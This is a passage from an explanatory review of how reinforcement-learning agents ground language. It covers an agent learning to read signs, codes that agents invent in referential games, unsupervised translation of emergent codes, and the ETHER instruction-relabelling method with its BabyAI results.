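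Both comparisons used maps, so the evidence that text would give the same pattern is indirect. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or direct extension of the experiment.

### Whether this counts as language supervision

Liu and colleagues say that their agent learned language without direct language supervision. This is true in the sense that none of its training signals depended on someone knowing what the words mean. The rewards, identity numbers and demonstrations would all be the same if the sign were blank, and the demonstrations were used only for the task policy.

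On the other hand, the decoder receives something very similar to a label. Whenever the agent passes the sign during training, the decoder has to predict a code for the office's location from a picture of a sentence describing it. An image-captioning model learns from similar pairs in the opposite direction. The main difference is that no one labelled the location, because the encoder and the task policy had learned the code from rewards and identity numbers. But the pairs are useful only because the signs are true. Random signs would carry no information about z, so DREAM would gain nothing by visiting them.

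The agent is best described as having paired data but no explicit language supervision. This difference could matter in practice because shops, roads and machines already have signs and labels that people keep reasonably accurate for one another, and an agent could learn from these without anyone writing a reward for each sentence. Such text would be harder to learn from than the office signs, which always state the one fact the agent needs and are written from a grammar with only 17 different words, most of them about position.

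Training also encouraged the agent to read more than the task itself did. The final score doesn't depend on how long the agent explores, but in the grid building the exploration policy received a penalty for each step, which favours visiting the sign over a long search. The agent still learned to read in the 3D building, which had no such penalty, although a discount on later rewards gave it some reason to find the information early.

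Whether language is learned as a by-product is separate from how much supervision the learner had. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that language models acquire many skills indirectly, because the skills help them predict the next word. Those skills are by-products, even though every training target is a word. EMMA is the reverse case. Its task fails the third criterion because it needed the manual to tell enemies from goals in *Messenger*, but its reward didn't depend on the text. Making reading optional changes how much incentive the agent has to read, but the agent still learns meanings from how the text matches the world.

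### Codes that agents invent

The office agent reads but never writes, whereas children also use words to get other people to do things. In research on emergent communication, agents send each other messages to succeed at a shared task, using symbols that have no meaning when training starts. One reason to study emergent communication is that networks trained only on text do far worse than people who have been exposed to a similar amount of language. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) suggests that experience other than language may explain part of this gap, and agents that invent a code get such experience as they learn it.

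A common setup is the referential game. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a version in which the sender sees two photographs, for example of a dog and a car, with the car marked as the target. The sender sends one symbol to the receiver, which sees the same photographs in random order and picks one. Both agents earn a reward if the receiver picks the car. They learn to communicate successfully without being told which symbols to use.

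These symbols are grounded in the sense that they connect what one agent sees to what the other does, but they needn't correspond to any human word. Choosing between two pictures takes only one bit, so the agents could manage with one symbol for "the brighter picture" and another for "the darker picture". Bouchacourt and Baroni found that trained agents did nearly as well on patches of random noise as on photographs, so the symbols evidently didn't mean "dog" or "car".

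Invented codes can differ from human language in other ways. In a game about colours and shapes, agents settled on a separate symbol for each property only when the researchers allowed very few symbols and removed one agent's memory. In another game, agents used the longest messages for the most frequent things, while people tend to use short words for them. Lazaridou and Baroni explain that long messages are easier to tell apart and take a network no effort to produce.

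It can even be hard to tell whether agents are communicating through their messages. Some pass on information through the number of turns they take, whatever the messages contain. If agents do worse without the message channel, the reason may be that its extra network capacity had helped them train. A better test is to change a message and measure how the receiver's action changes, which applies the causal test of grounding to a pair of agents. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) notes that most studies don't check whether agents that coordinate successfully interpret their symbols the same way.

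Translating an invented code into English raises the same problem as matching words to concepts without paired examples. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried this with agents that described photographs in messages of six symbols. Their translation system learned from separate collections of messages and English captions, without being told which message matched which caption. The translations captured the main objects but not all the fine details. In the best of four versions of the game, they scored 9.2 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human wording, compared with 0.07 for messages from agents that communicated at random. The captions described the same photographs that the agents had seen, which should have made the matching easier. Each training run produced its own code, so a dictionary for one pair of agents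 may not work for another.

Researchers can steer the agents' code towards English from the start, but training on the task tends to make it drift away again. In one experiment, a language model trained on English kept the messages fluent, but the agents could still use "dogs" to refer to cats. Training the agents on captions as well reduces this drift, but it reintroduces explicit language supervision. Agents built on large language models now mostly communicate in ordinary human language, although *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that it is poorly suited to coordinating them.

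### Using an invented code to follow instructions

*ETHER* adds an invented code to HIGhER, the method that learns from successful episodes how to relabel failed ones.

The ETHER agent also plays a referential game with images from its own episodes. A speaker network describes an image in up to ten symbols, and a listener network must pick it out from 32 candidates. The two networks see differently blurred, recoloured or shifted versions of the image, which is meant to make them communicate about objects rather than pixels. They share their first vision layers with the agent, so the game also trains the agent's vision. After a failed episode, the speaker writes a replacement instruction, and the listener judges at which steps the agent fulfilled it.

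For this to help with English instructions, the code should resemble English. The speaker therefore also trains on the final images and instructions of successful episodes, which is explicit language supervision. A second version, ETHER+, adds an objective based on what the agent sees along the way. An agent that has to "pick up the blue ball" tends to see blue things and balls during the episode, and this is true to some extent even if it moves at random. For each word w and image s, the objective in essence reduces

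(y − cos(λ_w, f(s)))²,

where λ_w is the word's vector, f(s) is the image's vector, and y is close to 1 if the instruction contains the word and close to −1 if it doesn't. Words that are in every instruction, such as "pick" and "up", have no weight. The objective resembles the language prediction that Hermann and colleagues used in 2017.

The table shows results on a BabyAI task after 200,000 observations. The last two columns show how often the speaker used an English word for the colour or shape of any object in view.

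| Agent | Instructions completed | Colour word used | Shape word used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relabelling (R2D2) | 16.5% | – | – |
| HIGhER with a learned success check, four versions | 14.8–18.1% | – | – |
| ETHER | 27.6% | 9% | 0% |
| ETHER+ | 27.2% | 33% | 0% |

The game clearly helped the agent, but making the code more like English did not. ETHER's speaker used correct colour words about as often as expected by chance, yet the agent completed as many instructions as ETHER+ did. The game may have helped by improving the agent's vision. Or, as with HIGhER, even badly relabelled episodes may have taught the agent to pick things up. Testing an agent that plays the game without relabelling would help separate these explanations.

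The 33% also comes from a lenient measure, which gives the speaker credit for naming the colour of any visible object. Both versions scored zero on stricter measures, such as whether the speaker named both the colour and the shape of one object.

An invented code can be useful without resembling English. Denamganaï's *EReLELA* describes an agent that uses such a code to summarise what it has seen and guide its exploration. The agent performed about as well as those that used natural-language descriptions.
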